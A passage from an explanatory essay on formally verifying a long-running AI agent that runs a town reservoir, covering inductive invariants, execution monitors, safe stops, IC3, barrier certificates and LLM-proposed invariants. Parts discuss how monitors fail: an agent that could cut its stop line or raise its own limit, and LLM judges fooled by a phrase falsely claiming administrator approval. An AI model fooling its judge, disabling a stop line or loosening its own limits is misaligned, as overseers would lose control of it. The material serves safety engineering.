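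An inductive invariant is a condition on states, and only the metre limit is already in that form. For each of the others, the prover has to add something to the state, make the requirement more specific, or use another kind of proof.

### Running totals and timers

The metre limit passes the step check without modification. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the term "safety envelope" for a set of allowed states like this one, which excludes states that are unacceptable regardless of the agent's goals.

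The chemical budget is harder because the level, the gate position and the program's current line don't reveal how much the agent has released since it started. The prover therefore adds a history variable, which is a variable that records a fact about the past. Let u be the total released so far, in kilograms. The budget is then the condition u ≤ 3,000. It is true at the start, when u = 0, but the step check fails, because a release of 20 kg from u = 2,990 takes the total to 3,010. So the builders add a guard, a test that the program must pass before it releases r kilograms:

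u + r ≤ 3,000.

A release that passes the guard leaves u at 3,000 or less, and no other step changes u, so the condition is now inductive.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the same test to an AI assistant that can transfer money. A gate in front of the payment tool allows a transfer only if it keeps the day's total to that recipient within a cap.

Some history variables exist only in the proof, but u has to be stored in the agent's memory because the guard reads it. The stored value has to persist for 30 years. If a power failure resets it to zero, the agent can spend the whole budget again.

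Instead of storing a total, the builders could cap releases at 11 grams an hour, or about 2,900 kg over 30 years. But that guarantee would expire soon after 30 years, while the guard works for any length of service. The cap would also prevent the agent from releasing a large dose when algae appear.

A lifetime total takes little memory, since the agent never has to count past 3,000. A rolling limit, such as 150 kg in any 12 months, takes more, because the agent has to store 8,760 hourly amounts and subtract each one when it becomes a year old. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes a similar difference between rules for monitors. A simple logic of past events can express "an alarm fires within k steps", but a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs an encoding of this kind or a logic with arithmetic.

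The requirement that the agent carry out a stop command within 60 seconds needs a timer. Let t be the number of seconds since a stop command that the agent has not yet carried out. The requirement is then t ≤ 60. A model with hourly steps can't express this, so the prover has to use one-second steps.

The condition t ≤ 60 isn't inductive, because the agent could be at t = 60 with the job unfinished. As with the braking vehicle, the prover has to include what the agent still needs. Suppose it looks for commands every 20 seconds and then takes up to 30 seconds to move the gate to a resting position and hand over control. Let q be the longest time it may still need. When a command arrives, t = 0 and q is at most 50, so

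t + q ≤ 50.

Each second adds one to t and subtracts at least one from q, so the condition remains true. Since q is never negative, t never exceeds 50. This is a safety property because it has a deadline; "the agent eventually obeys every stop command" would be a liveness property.

### What a monitor can enforce

The guard on chemical releases works however the agent chooses its actions, because the step check only has to cover the guard. Even if the agent were a neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict, it would keep to the budget. Builders can't treat every requirement this way.

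*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that execution monitors, which track a system's steps and halt it if the next one would violate a policy, can enforce only safety properties. A monitor has access to only one run, so it must evaluate each run separately. It has no information about future steps, so it can't allow a violation that later steps might correct. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any policy that fits these restrictions is a safety property.

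Schneider described such monitors as automata that store information about the past and use it to permit or refuse each step. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, so the monitor needs to record only whether a read has occurred. The guard on releases records a total instead. Rules for AI agents often have the same form. *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a monitor for the packaged skills that such agents use, gives the example of a rule that allows an action only after a particular check.

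Ray proved an exact version of the result for gates that decide before each action. Such a gate can enforce a policy without disturbing compliant behaviour if and only if the policy allows at least one run, the policy is a safety property, and the gate's memory is rich enough to recognize violations. It can't enforce the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment, because it can't undo a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment would also block runs in which the confirmation would have come.

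Monitors can't enforce every safety property either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can halt a program, but time keeps passing. The 60-second deadline is a rule of this kind. If the agent has not moved the gate after 59 seconds, halting the agent will not move it.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can ban logins for three time units after a failure, because it controls logins, but it can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. That rule is violated when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor can't stop the clock. The reservoir's builders must therefore prove beforehand that the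 agent will meet its deadline.

A monitor can also observe the river rising but cannot prevent it. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no external effect. This is reasonable for a payment, but if a monitor blocks a gate command, the water may keep rising. To protect the metre limit, the monitor would have to intervene early enough for another action to work.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for agents built on language models, concludes that runtime monitors provide only one-step or short-horizon guarantees. The chemical budget is an exception. A monitor that checks one step at a time can give a guarantee for any horizon if the condition it checks is inductive and the environment can't break it on its own.

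### Safe stops

"Operators can always bring the system to a safe stop" is a branching-time claim. It concerns the different futures possible from each state, rather than any single run. If nobody stops the agent in 30 years, that run doesn't show whether they could have, since a system with a dead stop button can produce the same run as one with a working button.

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) includes such a claim among 30 properties for systems of cooperating AI agents. The claim is that the system can always reach a state in which the main agent replies to the user. The paper writes it as EF(reply), where E means "in some future" and F means "eventually". Checked at the initial state, this formula establishes only that a reply is reachable from that state. To cover every reachable state, it needs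 the prefix AG, so the operators' requirement would be AG EF(safe stop).

Even that is too weak, because it is true if a stop succeeds in only one possible future, perhaps one in which it doesn't rain. It is also hard to transfer from a model to a real dam. Provers usually work with a sound model, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. Such a model is enough to prove the metre limit, because if no run of the model breaks the limit, no real run does. But a stop may succeed only in the extra runs, which the real system can't produce.

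Both problems disappear if the builders choose a specific stopping procedure and prove that it works whatever the river does. Suppose that after a stop command the gate stays in its resting position and a crew takes over within five hours. Until then nobody corrects the level, so it can move by six centimetres an hour:

x′ = x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.06.

A state is recoverable if the procedure can still keep the system safe from there. The prover finds these states by working backwards from the crew's arrival. When the crew arrives, any deviation up to a metre is acceptable. An hour earlier it must be at most 0.94, and five hours earlier at most 0.70. The requirement is now a condition on states:

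|x| ≤ 0.7, and the stop line to the gate works.

The condition on the level is inductive while the agent is running, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.69, which is below 0.7. If the crew took seven hours, the bound would be 0.58 and the step check would fail. That result would be correct, because under the worst inflow the level comes arbitrarily close to 0.6 and so would exceed the bound.

The part about the stop line is inductive only if no step can disable the line. An agent that can change its own network settings may be able to cut the line while the water is on target, so the builders must guard those settings. If lightning can destroy the line, they can design the gate so that losing the line starts the stopping procedure. The backward calculation is the same when a simple backup controller takes over instead of a crew.

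### Eventual repair

"A repair eventually follows any damage to the gate" is a liveness property, so a gate that breaks in year 2 and is still broken in year 30 doesn't violate it. Proving it requires a ranking function, a falling quantity like the one Floyd used to show that programs stop. If the repair consisted of 12 jobs and the crew finished one every hour, the number of jobs left would be a ranking function. This would work because the number is whole, whereas a quantity that goes from 1 to ½ to ¼ and so on can fall for ever without reaching zero.

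But storms interrupt the work, and r doesn't fall during a storm. The prover can add a second number s, the hours left until the crew finishes its current job, and compare the pairs (r, s) in dictionary order, looking at s only when r is the same. Each hour, either s falls while r stays the same, or the crew finishes a job and r falls. When r falls, s can restart at any whole number, depending on the weather during the next job. No sequence of such pairs can fall for ever, so the crew eventually finishes. The proof assumes that every delay is finite. If storms could follow one another for ever, there would be no ranking function, and the repair might never end.

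If the world model also limits each job to 80 hours including delays, the whole repair takes at most 960 hours, or 40 days. The town can then require a repair within 40 days, a safety property that the prover can handle with a timer. This is usually the better requirement for an agent with a fixed service life, because the agent can violate it during that life. The version without a deadline is useful when nobody can give a reliable one, for instance when the manufacturer won't say when a spare part will arrive.

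### Requirements on many runs at once

The agent reads household meters to predict how much water the town will use. Suppose its bulletin announces that the gate will be 40% open tomorrow. We can't tell from a single run whether one family's readings influenced this figure, because that depends on what the agent would have published if those readings had been different and everything else the same.

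In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) defined a hyperproperty as a requirement on a system's whole set of runs. One of their examples is noninterference, which requires that removing the commands of users with access to secrets does not change what other users observe.

Provers can turn some hyperproperties into ordinary invariants. Clarkson and Schneider defined a k-safety hyperproperty as one whose every violation shows up in at most k finite runs. They proved that a system satisfies a k-safety hyperproperty exactly when k copies of the system, run side by side, satisfy a corresponding safety property. The bulletin needs two copies, which start with the same public data but different household readings. The invariant is that the copies agree on everything except the stored readings. To preserve it, any instruction that writes to memory outside those readings must compute its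 result from data on which the copies agree. The talk *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)* describes how engineers can apply this method with tools that already check industrial designs.

The strict requirement is false at the reservoir because households lower the level when they use water, and the level affects the bulletin. The town must decide how much influence to accept. It could compare only runs with the same total consumption in every hour. The bulletin could then reveal the total, but not how the households divided it.

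A monitor can't enforce the requirement itself because it observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule, for example that the program writing the bulletin never opens the file of meter readings. Schneider noted that every monitor said to prevent information flow enforces a stricter policy of this kind.

Other hyperproperties don't reduce to a fixed number of copies. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on the mean response time over all runs. No finite set of slow runs proves a violation, because enough quick runs could still bring the mean down.

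Another of their examples is a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A version that always outputs the secret does only what the original could do, but it reveals the secret. Proving this kind of secrecy for a sound model therefore does not prove it for the real system. The two-copy proof does hold for the real system, because removing runs can't create a pair of runs that disagree.

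The limit on failure probability also concerns the whole set of runs, and it depends on how likely each run is. Suppose the hourly inflow almost always stays below six centimetres but has a tiny chance of being much larger. Some possible run then breaks the metre limit, so the limit is not an invariant, however small the chance. An invariant separates possible states from impossible ones, regardless of how likely the possible ones are. The prover needs a probabilistic certificate instead, typically a function of the state whose expected value bounds the probability of failure. For language-model agents, *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a learned Markov chain, a model that gives each step a probability, to compute the probability that a requirement will hold. The result is only as accurate as the learned probabilities.

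### The residents' benefit

There is no agreement on which states benefit the residents. Farmers downstream want more water in a dry summer, and people with boats want the level kept high. Some of the residents of year 30 have not been born. The builders can prove that a proxy holds, such as that the taps never run dry and the reservoir never floods, but the proof doesn't show whether the proxy serves the residents.

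Even simple rules can have a smaller gap of this kind. Schneider noted that his ban on sending messages after reading a file captures the informal rule only if the formal definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, some of which may be deep in the system. He recommended deriving consequences from the formal rule, or trying it on scenarios, to check whether the results match what people meant.

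The builders could also use a language model to judge whether each action benefits the residents, and add a gate that allows only approved actions. "The agent has taken only approved actions" is then an inductive invariant, but it doesn't guarantee that every action benefits the residents, because the model's judgments can be wrong.

Ray tested whether judges could tell attackers' instructions from those of legitimate users, which should be an easier question. He gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions. The best judge ranked a random attack above a random legitimate instruction about 86% of the time. When Ray added a short phrase claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of attacks missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test. An agent that spent 30 years looking for actions its judge would approve might well find such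 phrases by itself.

### Agents that do nothing

Schneider observed that ruling out more runs can't violate a safety property, so a policy that forbids everything enforces them all. An agent that never releases any chemical stays within its budget forever, and one that never publishes a bulletin never reveals anybody's meter readings. One of Schneider's example policies forbids a provider whose customer has paid from doing anything except delivering the service. A provider that takes the money and then does nothing complies with this policy. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* pairs the requirement that an agent never hold two conflicting commitments with the requirement that it eventually respond to every urgent request. An agent that never commits to anything meets only the first.

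If the level starts at ten centimetres and the agent does nothing, the level can exceed the one-metre limit in the sixteenth hour. An agent has to act to stay within limits on things that the environment can change, but it can usually satisfy limits on its own actions by doing nothing.

Ray found the same problem in practice. He used a statistical method to set each judge's threshold so that a gate would miss at most 5% of violations. For all 23 judges, the resulting rule blocked everything. In a separate test of 949 tasks with a working agent, one gate cut successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

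Gates that check explicit rules may reduce task performance less. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports perfect compliance on several benchmarks, with task performance at least as good as with existing guardrails. Its gate checks formal constraints on the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't need a judge to interpret instructions.

Builders should therefore pair each restriction with a progress requirement. Alongside the chemical budget, the town could require the agent to treat every algal bloom within 48 hours. An idle agent would violate this requirement once a bloom went untreated for that long.

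But the two requirements can now conflict. An agent that has used all 3,000 kg by year 12 can't treat the next bloom. Suppose a treatment takes 20 kg and the world model allows at most four blooms a year. Let m be the number of treatments that the agent may still need before the end of its service. The condition

u + 20m ≤ 3,000

holds at the start, when m = 120 and the left side is 2,400. A treatment adds 20 to u and takes one from m, so it leaves the sum unchanged. The guard lets the agent use chemicals for other purposes only out of the remaining 600 kg. Like v² ≤ 2bd for the vehicle, the condition keeps enough in reserve for what the agent will have to do later. However, it covers only 30 years, because no fixed budget can pay for treatments for ever.

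### Limits that become wrong

If the climate warms and there are six blooms a year from the start, the agent needs 3,600 kg. Its guard will keep it within the 3,000 kg budget throughout, so it will run out after 25 years and leave later blooms untreated. Limits can also be too loose. Toxicologists may discover that the chemical harms fish at half the permitted amount, or the town may build houses on the shore that flood when the water is 80 centimetres above target. The agent can then do damage while keeping within every limit that its builders proved, even if the river behaves as the model predicts.

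One solution is to make the limit part of the state, so that operators can change it. Let L be the current limit in metres and |x| ≤ L the requirement. If the level is 0.9 metres too high and the operators suddenly reduce L to 0.8, they violate the requirement themselves. The step check shows how fast they can lower L. If |x| ≤ L now, the deviation an hour later is at most 0.9L + 0.06, so L can safely fall to that value in that hour. The limit can therefore go from 1 metre to 0.8 in seven hours, soon enough to protect the new houses if the operators plan ahead. It can't safely reach 0.5 metres, because the agent can't hold the level that closely under the worst inflow.

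An agent that can change L can always satisfy |x| ≤ L by raising it, so an adjustable limit needs a guard that accepts changes only from authorized operators. The guarantee then depends on who holds that authority in year 30 and how well they understand the dam. A fixed limit avoids this dependence, but nobody can correct it. A reasonable compromise is to let operators lower L and raise it again, but never above the one metre at which water spills over the dam.

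The builders could also make the agent's permission to run expire. A timer would count the time since the last review of the limits, and the agent would begin a safe stop before the count reached five years. The agent then couldn't run for 30 years on limits that nobody had reviewed. But if the town forgets a review, the agent will stop, and a crew still has to arrive within five hours.

The table sets out how the eight requirements differ. Its last column concerns a monitor that can only block actions or halt the agent.

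| Requirement | Kind of claim | What the proof needs | Can the monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level within a metre | Safety property, already a condition on states | The step check | No, because the river keeps moving the level |
| Lifetime chemical budget | Safety property that depends on the past | A running total and a guard on each release | Yes |
| Stop within 60 seconds | Safety property with a deadline | A timer and a bound on the time still needed | No, because it can't stop time |
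| Safe stop always possible | Branching-time claim | A specific stopping procedure and its recoverable states | Only against the agent's own actions, such as disabling the stop line |
| Eventual repair | Liveness property | A ranking function, or a deadline and a timer | No |
| Private readings don't influence the bulletin | Hyperproperty | An invariant of two copies run together | Only by enforcing a stricter rule about access to data |
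| Failure probability below 1% | Claim about the probabilities of runs | A probabilistic certificate | No, because one run doesn't show a probability |
| Residents' benefit | No agreed formal statement | A proxy that people have chosen | Only the proxy, if it is itself enforceable |

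## How inductive invariants are found and checked

Most of the town's requirements reduce to an inductive invariant, and so far a person has had to find each one by reasoning about the system. The inequality v² ≤ 2bd came from the physics of braking, and u + 20m ≤ 3,000 came from counting the remaining treatments. A real control program may have thousands of variables, so engineers would rather have a computer search for the invariant. Checking a proposed invariant is usually easier than finding one, because the check concerns a single step.

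### IC3 on a system of four states

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, is a leading method for finding inductive invariants of circuits and finite-state programs. Aaron Bradley published it in 2011. It builds an invariant out of many small conditions, and finds each one by searching for ways the system could reach an unsafe state.

Suppose the reservoir's gate motor has a factory test mode, in which it ignores the water level. The motor can switch on and off in either mode, but no step changes the mode. There are four states:

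- A: test mode off, motor off (the initial state)
- B: test mode off, motor on
- C: test mode on, motor off
- D: test mode on, motor on (unsafe)

The requirement "never D" is true but not inductive, because C satisfies it and has a step to D.

IC3 works with a sequence of sets called frames. Frame Fᵢ contains every state that the system can reach within i steps, and possibly others. F₀ is exactly the set of initial states, {A}. After checking that A is safe and cannot reach D in one step, IC3 starts F₁ as the set of all safe states, {A, B, C}.

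1. Find a bad predecessor. A solver looks for a state in F₁ with a step to D, and finds C.
2. Block it. C does no harm if the system can't reach it within one step. The solver looks for a step from F₀ to C. A has no such step, so IC3 may remove C from F₁.
3. Generalise. The condition "not both test mode on and motor off" excludes only C. IC3 tries to exclude more states by dropping part of the description. If it drops "test mode on", the condition becomes "the motor is on", which is false in the initial state. If it drops "motor off", the condition becomes "test mode is off". This is true in A and after every step from A, so IC3 adds it to F₁, leaving {A, B}.
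4. Compare frames. No state in F₁ now has a step to D, so IC3 opens F₂, again starting with all the safe states. Every step from A or B leaves test mode off, so the condition carries over and F₂ shrinks to {A, B} as well. The two frames agree, and IC3 stops.

Every step from F₁ ends in F₂, which is the same set, so no step leaves F₁. F₁ also contains the initial state and no unsafe states, so "test mode is off" meets all three obligations of the proof rule.

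In a longer run, the solver may find that a state IC3 is trying to block has a predecessor in the previous frame. IC3 then tries to block the predecessor first. If this backward search reaches an initial state, IC3 has found a real violation. Each query covers one step, whereas a k-induction query covers k steps at once.

Generalisation makes little difference with four states. But if the state also included a 16-bit hour counter, there would be 65,536 versions of C. Without generalisation, the solver would find them one at a time, whereas the condition "test mode is off" excludes them all at once.

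A poor generalisation can waste a lot of time. *Agentic-IC3* (Fan, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two copies of a controller that must finish at the same moment, a two-copy check like the one for the town's bulletin. A conventional tool generalised a blocked state to the condition that the first copy is not in its final phase. That condition is true after one step but false later, so it can't be part of the invariant. The useful condition is that both copies are always in the same phase.

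On a finite system, IC3 always stops. Each frame contains the one before it, so if no two neighbouring frames were equal, each would have at least one more state than the last, and the states would run out. But this can take far too long in practice. *CIll* (2026) reports that 46 of the cases in the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition could not be solved by any tool.

### Barrier certificates

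For a water level that changes continuously, the check uses Nagumo's condition that the motion at the boundary of the set never goes outward. In 2004, Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie turned this idea into a search for a function B of the state, which they called a barrier certificate. B is at most zero where the system may go and positive where it must not. If the state changes at the rate dx/dt = f(x, w), where w is the disturbance, one version of the conditions is:

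- B(x) ≤ 0 for every initial state x
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x
- ∇B(x) · f(x, w) < 0 whenever B(x) = 0, for every allowed w

The expression ∇B(x) · f(x, w) is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The system could become unsafe only if B rose from zero to a positive value, but B is always falling when it is at zero.

Suppose the reservoir agent adjusts the gate continuously instead of once an hour, so that dx/dt = −0.1x + w, with |w| ≤ 0.06 metres an hour. Let B(x) = x² − 1. This is negative for starting levels within ten centimetres of the target, and positive when the level is more than a metre away. At the boundary, where |x| = 1, the rate of change of B is

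2x(−0.1x + w) = −0.2x² + 2xw ≤ −0.2 + 0.12 = −0.08.

B is therefore a barrier certificate, and the level stays within the one-metre limit at every moment, not only on the hour. For the half-metre limit, the corresponding function is x² − 0.25. Its rate of change at the boundary can reach +0.01, so the check fails, as it did in the hourly model.

The inequality in the third condition has to be strict. Suppose x rises at one metre an hour, and we choose B(x) = x³. When x = 0, the rate of change of B is 3x² = 0, so B would satisfy a condition that required only "≤ 0". But x passes through zero and keeps rising. Because x³ is flat at the boundary, its rate of change there doesn't show whether x is rising or falling.

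To find a barrier certificate, engineers usually choose a form for B, such as a polynomial of degree four, and use an optimisation program to search for the coefficients. Prajna and Jadbabaie did this for systems described by polynomials. Optimisation programs round their numbers, so the result still needs an exact check. *Differential Equation Axiomatization* (2018) shows that this is always possible for conditions written in real arithmetic, by giving proof rules that can settle whether any such condition is an invariant of the given differential equations.

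### Choosing the actions

These methods take the agent's rule for moving the gate as fixed. When the half-metre check fails, the builders don't know whether the river makes the requirement impossible or the rule is to blame. To find out, they can look for a robust controlled invariant set. This is a set C of states with the following property:

for every x ∈ C there is an action u such that, for every allowed disturbance w, the next state is in C.

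The agent has to choose u before it knows the inflow w, so the same action must work for every inflow that the world model allows.

Let u be the change in level that the agent makes in an hour, so that x′ = x + u + w. The present rule removes ten centimetres when the level is a metre out, so the gate can manage |u| ≤ 0.1. If x = 0.5, the agent can choose u = −0.06, and the level will be at most 0.5 an hour later, whatever the river does. The range |x| ≤ 0.5 is therefore a robust controlled invariant set. The present rule removes only five centimetres at x = 0.5, but the town can have its tighter limit if the builders change the rule.

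A program can find the largest such set by working backwards. It starts with all the safe states and removes those from which no action guarantees a safe state an hour later. It then treats the remaining states as the safe ones and repeats the step until a round removes nothing. Suppose a worn gate can change the level by only five centimetres an hour, while the river can change it by six. With the one-metre limit, the first round removes levels more than 0.99 metres from target, the second removes those more than 0.98 metres away, and so on. After 95 rounds only |x| ≤ 0.05 is left, and the 96th removes that too. So no rule for moving this gate can meet the requirement for ever. Even if the level starts exactly on target, the best possible agent can guarantee only 95 safe hours.

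When there are infinitely many states, this procedure may go on forever, removing less and less each time. If it stops with a set that isn't empty, the builders can let the agent use any method to choose among the actions that are sure to keep it in the set.

### Undecidability

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether a given safety property holds. Any program that never touches the gate can be given a last line that opens it. The gate then stays shut exactly when the original program never finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls the discovery of loop invariants undecidable in general. An inductive invariant exists for every true safety property of the kind discussed here, but no method is certain to find one that people can check.

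This matters less for the reservoir than it may seem, because the theorem rules out one algorithm that works for every program, while the builders need a proof for one program that they write themselves. They can give the program a fixed amount of memory, avoid loops of unpredictable length and use arithmetic that a solver handles well. If the proof still fails, they can simplify the program. They can also leave a complicated planner unproved and put a simple guard between it and the gate, as they did with the chemical budget.

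Some restricted classes of system are decidable too. *Verification of Linear Dynamical Systems via O-Minimality of Real Numbers* (2024) considers systems in which each step multiplies the state by a fixed matrix, much as the agent multiplies x by 0.9. It shows that if the set of starting points is bounded and the matrix is diagonalisable, an algorithm can decide whether the system would remain safe if every step were off by some small amount ε. But a yes means only that some positive ε is tolerable, and the town needs to know whether six centimetres is.

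### The 2026 result on robust safety

The safety of a continuous system is hard to decide when the system comes arbitrarily close to an unsafe state without entering it. A computer can only approximate the system's path, and no finite precision is guaranteed to distinguish a near miss of unknown size from a collision. One solution is to require a safety margin. *Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, June 2026) shows how to do this while still allowing induction.

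The result covers polynomial differential equations over a limited time T. The sets of initial and safe states must be bounded and describable by polynomial inequalities. Such a system is robustly safe if all its initial states are safe and every path, including those that start on the edge of the initial set, stays strictly inside the safe set at all later times up to T.

The user also supplies a margin δ(t), which may be zero at the start but must be positive at all later times. The algorithm then gives one of two answers:

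- The system is robustly safe, in which case there is a formal proof.
- The system does not keep the margin, because an initial state is unsafe or some path comes closer than δ(t) to the unsafe states.

The algorithm can always give an answer because it can search for a proof and for a path that violates the margin at the same time, and at least one search must succeed. If the system is robustly safe but with less room than δ, both answers are true and the algorithm may give either. Finding a path that violates the margin therefore doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. The user can try again with a smaller δ, but a system that just touches its limit will fail at every δ.

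The new completeness result allows a zero margin at the start because an induction step must begin from every state that satisfies the invariant, and some of those states may border unsafe ones. Platzer and Qian illustrate this with a cart that must stay between positions −2 and 2 on a track. Every half second or sooner, a controller sets the cart's velocity to −1 if the position is 1 or more, +1 if it is −1 or less, and any value from −1 to 1 otherwise. The invariant is that both position and velocity are between −2 and 2. The step check must therefore include position −2, which has no gap between it and the unsafe positions. Earlier completeness results of this kind required a gap, so they didn't cover this step. The new one does, because the cart moves inward at once. A proof for one control cycle of up to half a second then covers any number of cycles.

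The proof splits the time into two parts. Just after the start, when the cart may still be very close to the edge, the proof uses algebra to show that the cart moves away from the edge at some minimum rate. After that, the cart is a definite distance from the edge, so a sufficiently accurate numerical approximation is enough to complete the proof.

For the reservoir, the main limitation is which disturbances the result allows. Platzer and Qian prove that robust safety is equivalent to tolerating an extra disturbance smaller than εtⁿ, for some positive ε and some n. If n is above zero, this limit is zero at the start of each cycle and grows from there. The river can add six centimetres an hour from the first moment, so robust safety alone doesn't guarantee that the reservoir can tolerate it. The builders also have to supply the invariant that joins the cycles, as Platzer and Qian did for the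 cart. The algorithm is guaranteed to finish, but Platzer and Qian leave more efficient proof procedures to future work.

### Invariants proposed by language models

In 2023, researchers were testing whether language models could suggest invariants, and several groups have published tools for this since 2025. A wrong suggestion can't invalidate the guarantee if a sound checker tests the suggestion. *Enhancing Word-Level Property Directed Reachability with LLM-Driven Semantic Guidance* (2026) therefore uses the model as a guide and has the verifier check every candidate independently.

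A correct suggestion may still not help prove the requirement. Wei and colleagues give the example of a loop whose variable x must never equal 700. The condition x > 0 is an invariant but doesn't rule out 700. The condition that x leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 rules it out, since 700 is a multiple of 7. Their tool therefore sends the checker two queries at the same time, one to test whether the suggestion is true and the other to test whether the requirement would follow from it.

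*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports solving every case in an older benchmark, Code2Inv, with reasoning models and a solver. Wei and colleagues used a harder set of 866 programs, which averaged 52 lines, compared with 18 to 25 in four earlier collections. Their checker, UAutomizer, verified suggestions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B for 342 programs and from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for 710. UAutomizer can also find invariants by itself, and on this benchmark the models mostly made proofs faster. With a limit of 60 seconds per program, GPT-5.2 helped to solve 21 programs that UAutomizer alone could not, but with 500 seconds it added just one.

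They did better on a separate set of programs that UAutomizer couldn't solve in ten minutes. Quokka solved 24 of them. Wei and colleagues also examined 50 suggestions on which the checker had timed out. Only seven were wrong, but 19 just repeated the requirement and nine were trivial.

Language models seem to help more when the search gives them smaller problems. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 29 protocols, which are rules that let several computers coordinate. A model inside IC3 suggests conditions to block particular bad states.

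| Method | Protocols solved, out of 29 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 inside IC3 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, inside IC3 | 27 |
| IC3PO, an older tool without a language model | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone, proposing whole invariants | 23 |

Claude Opus 4.6 alone made 44 attempts to find an inductive invariant for a protocol that lets computers agree on whether to commit or abort a transaction, then ran out of time. Many of its individual conditions were correct, but each attempt also included some that were too strong, and the failed check didn't show which ones. When the same model was used inside IC3, it needed two calls, and the whole search took 171 seconds. However, IC3PO was often faster on the protocols it could solve.

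The search used versions of the protocols with a fixed number of computers. A condition can be inductive for three computers but not for four, so Cao and colleagues needed a further proof for each protocol. They completed all 29 proofs with a proof assistant, and AI agents did most of the proof writing.

Results for hardware are also encouraging, though the test sets are small or the measures generous. Fan and colleagues solved 10 of 14 problems within an hour each, including four that none of the three comparison tools solved. *Large Lemma Miners* (Peled, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) reports a correct inductive argument for 90% of its problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one prompting set-up succeeded.

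In all of this work, the checker takes the system model and the requirement as given and tests the invariant against them. Suppose the reservoir's builders also had a language model write the world model, and the language model set the disturbance bound at four centimetres an hour instead of six. The half-metre limit would then pass the step check, since 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.04 = 0.49. The checker would be correct to accept the proof, but the proof would not hold for the real river.

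## Proofs of unlimited duration for neural-network controllers

So far, the reservoir agent has followed a rule that its builders wrote, which removes a tenth of the deviation every hour. Suppose they replace the rule with a neural network that learns to move the gate by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards for good results. The network trains in simulated episodes of limited length. If each episode covers a year, the builders again have no direct evidence about year 29.

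Let g(x) be the change in level that the network chooses when the deviation is x. The metre limit is inductive if

|x + g(x) + w| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.06.

If this is true, induction covers any number of hours, as it did for the written rule. But g is now a long formula that nobody designed, so checking even one step can be difficult.

### Why a network makes the step check hard

Most research on such proofs uses networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network reduces to a linear formula, so it is piecewise linear overall. With 270 neurons there are 2²⁷⁰ conceivable patterns of zeros, though far fewer occur when the network has only a few inputs. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*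 that deciding whether such a network can produce an unsafe output is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

The step check must also cover the network and the environment together, because a gate setting that is safe in a dry hour may be unsafe in a storm. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, explain why this check is hard for existing tools. SMT solvers, which handle logic and arithmetic together, can express the whole check, but the formula for the network is too large for them to solve. Specialised network verifiers can handle the network but usually can't express an environment that adds the network's output to the network's input, as x + g(x) does, or one that can respond in several ways.

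The number of state variables also affects how hard the check is. Suppose the gate moves continuously, so that g(x) is the rate at which the network changes the level. By Nagumo's condition, the builders need to check only the boundary points x = 1 and x = −1, which takes two runs of the network, however many neurons it has. With more variables, the boundary is a surface, and the network may have many linear pieces along it. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) proves that for linear systems and flat-sided sets, it is enough to check the corners of these pieces on the boundary. This test is exact, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly as neurons are added.

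### Enclosing the reachable states

In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) presented what they called the first method for proving a neural-network controller safe for unlimited time. The method starts with the initial states and computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach one step later. It repeats this from each new enclosure until the latest one lies entirely within the earlier ones. The union of the enclosures is then an inductive invariant. If it contains no unsafe state, the proof is complete.

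The enclosures have to be somewhat larger than the exact reachable ranges. In the reservoir example, exact enclosures would keep growing forever, as the reachable range does. If the agent follows its original rule and the program rounds each range up to the next ten centimetres, the limit on |x| grows from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The next limit is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.06 = 0.6 again, so the program stops with the invariant |x| ≤ 0.6.

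With several variables, the shape of the enclosures also matters. In one test by Bacci and colleagues, a neural-network cruise control adjusted the speed of a car following another. Boxes, which bound each variable separately, lost the connection between the cars' positions and grew until they included a crash. Octagons kept the connection but never stopped growing, because both cars kept moving. The proof worked when the researchers chose a shape that bounded the distance between the cars but not how far they had travelled.

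They trained networks with two hidden layers for three tasks:

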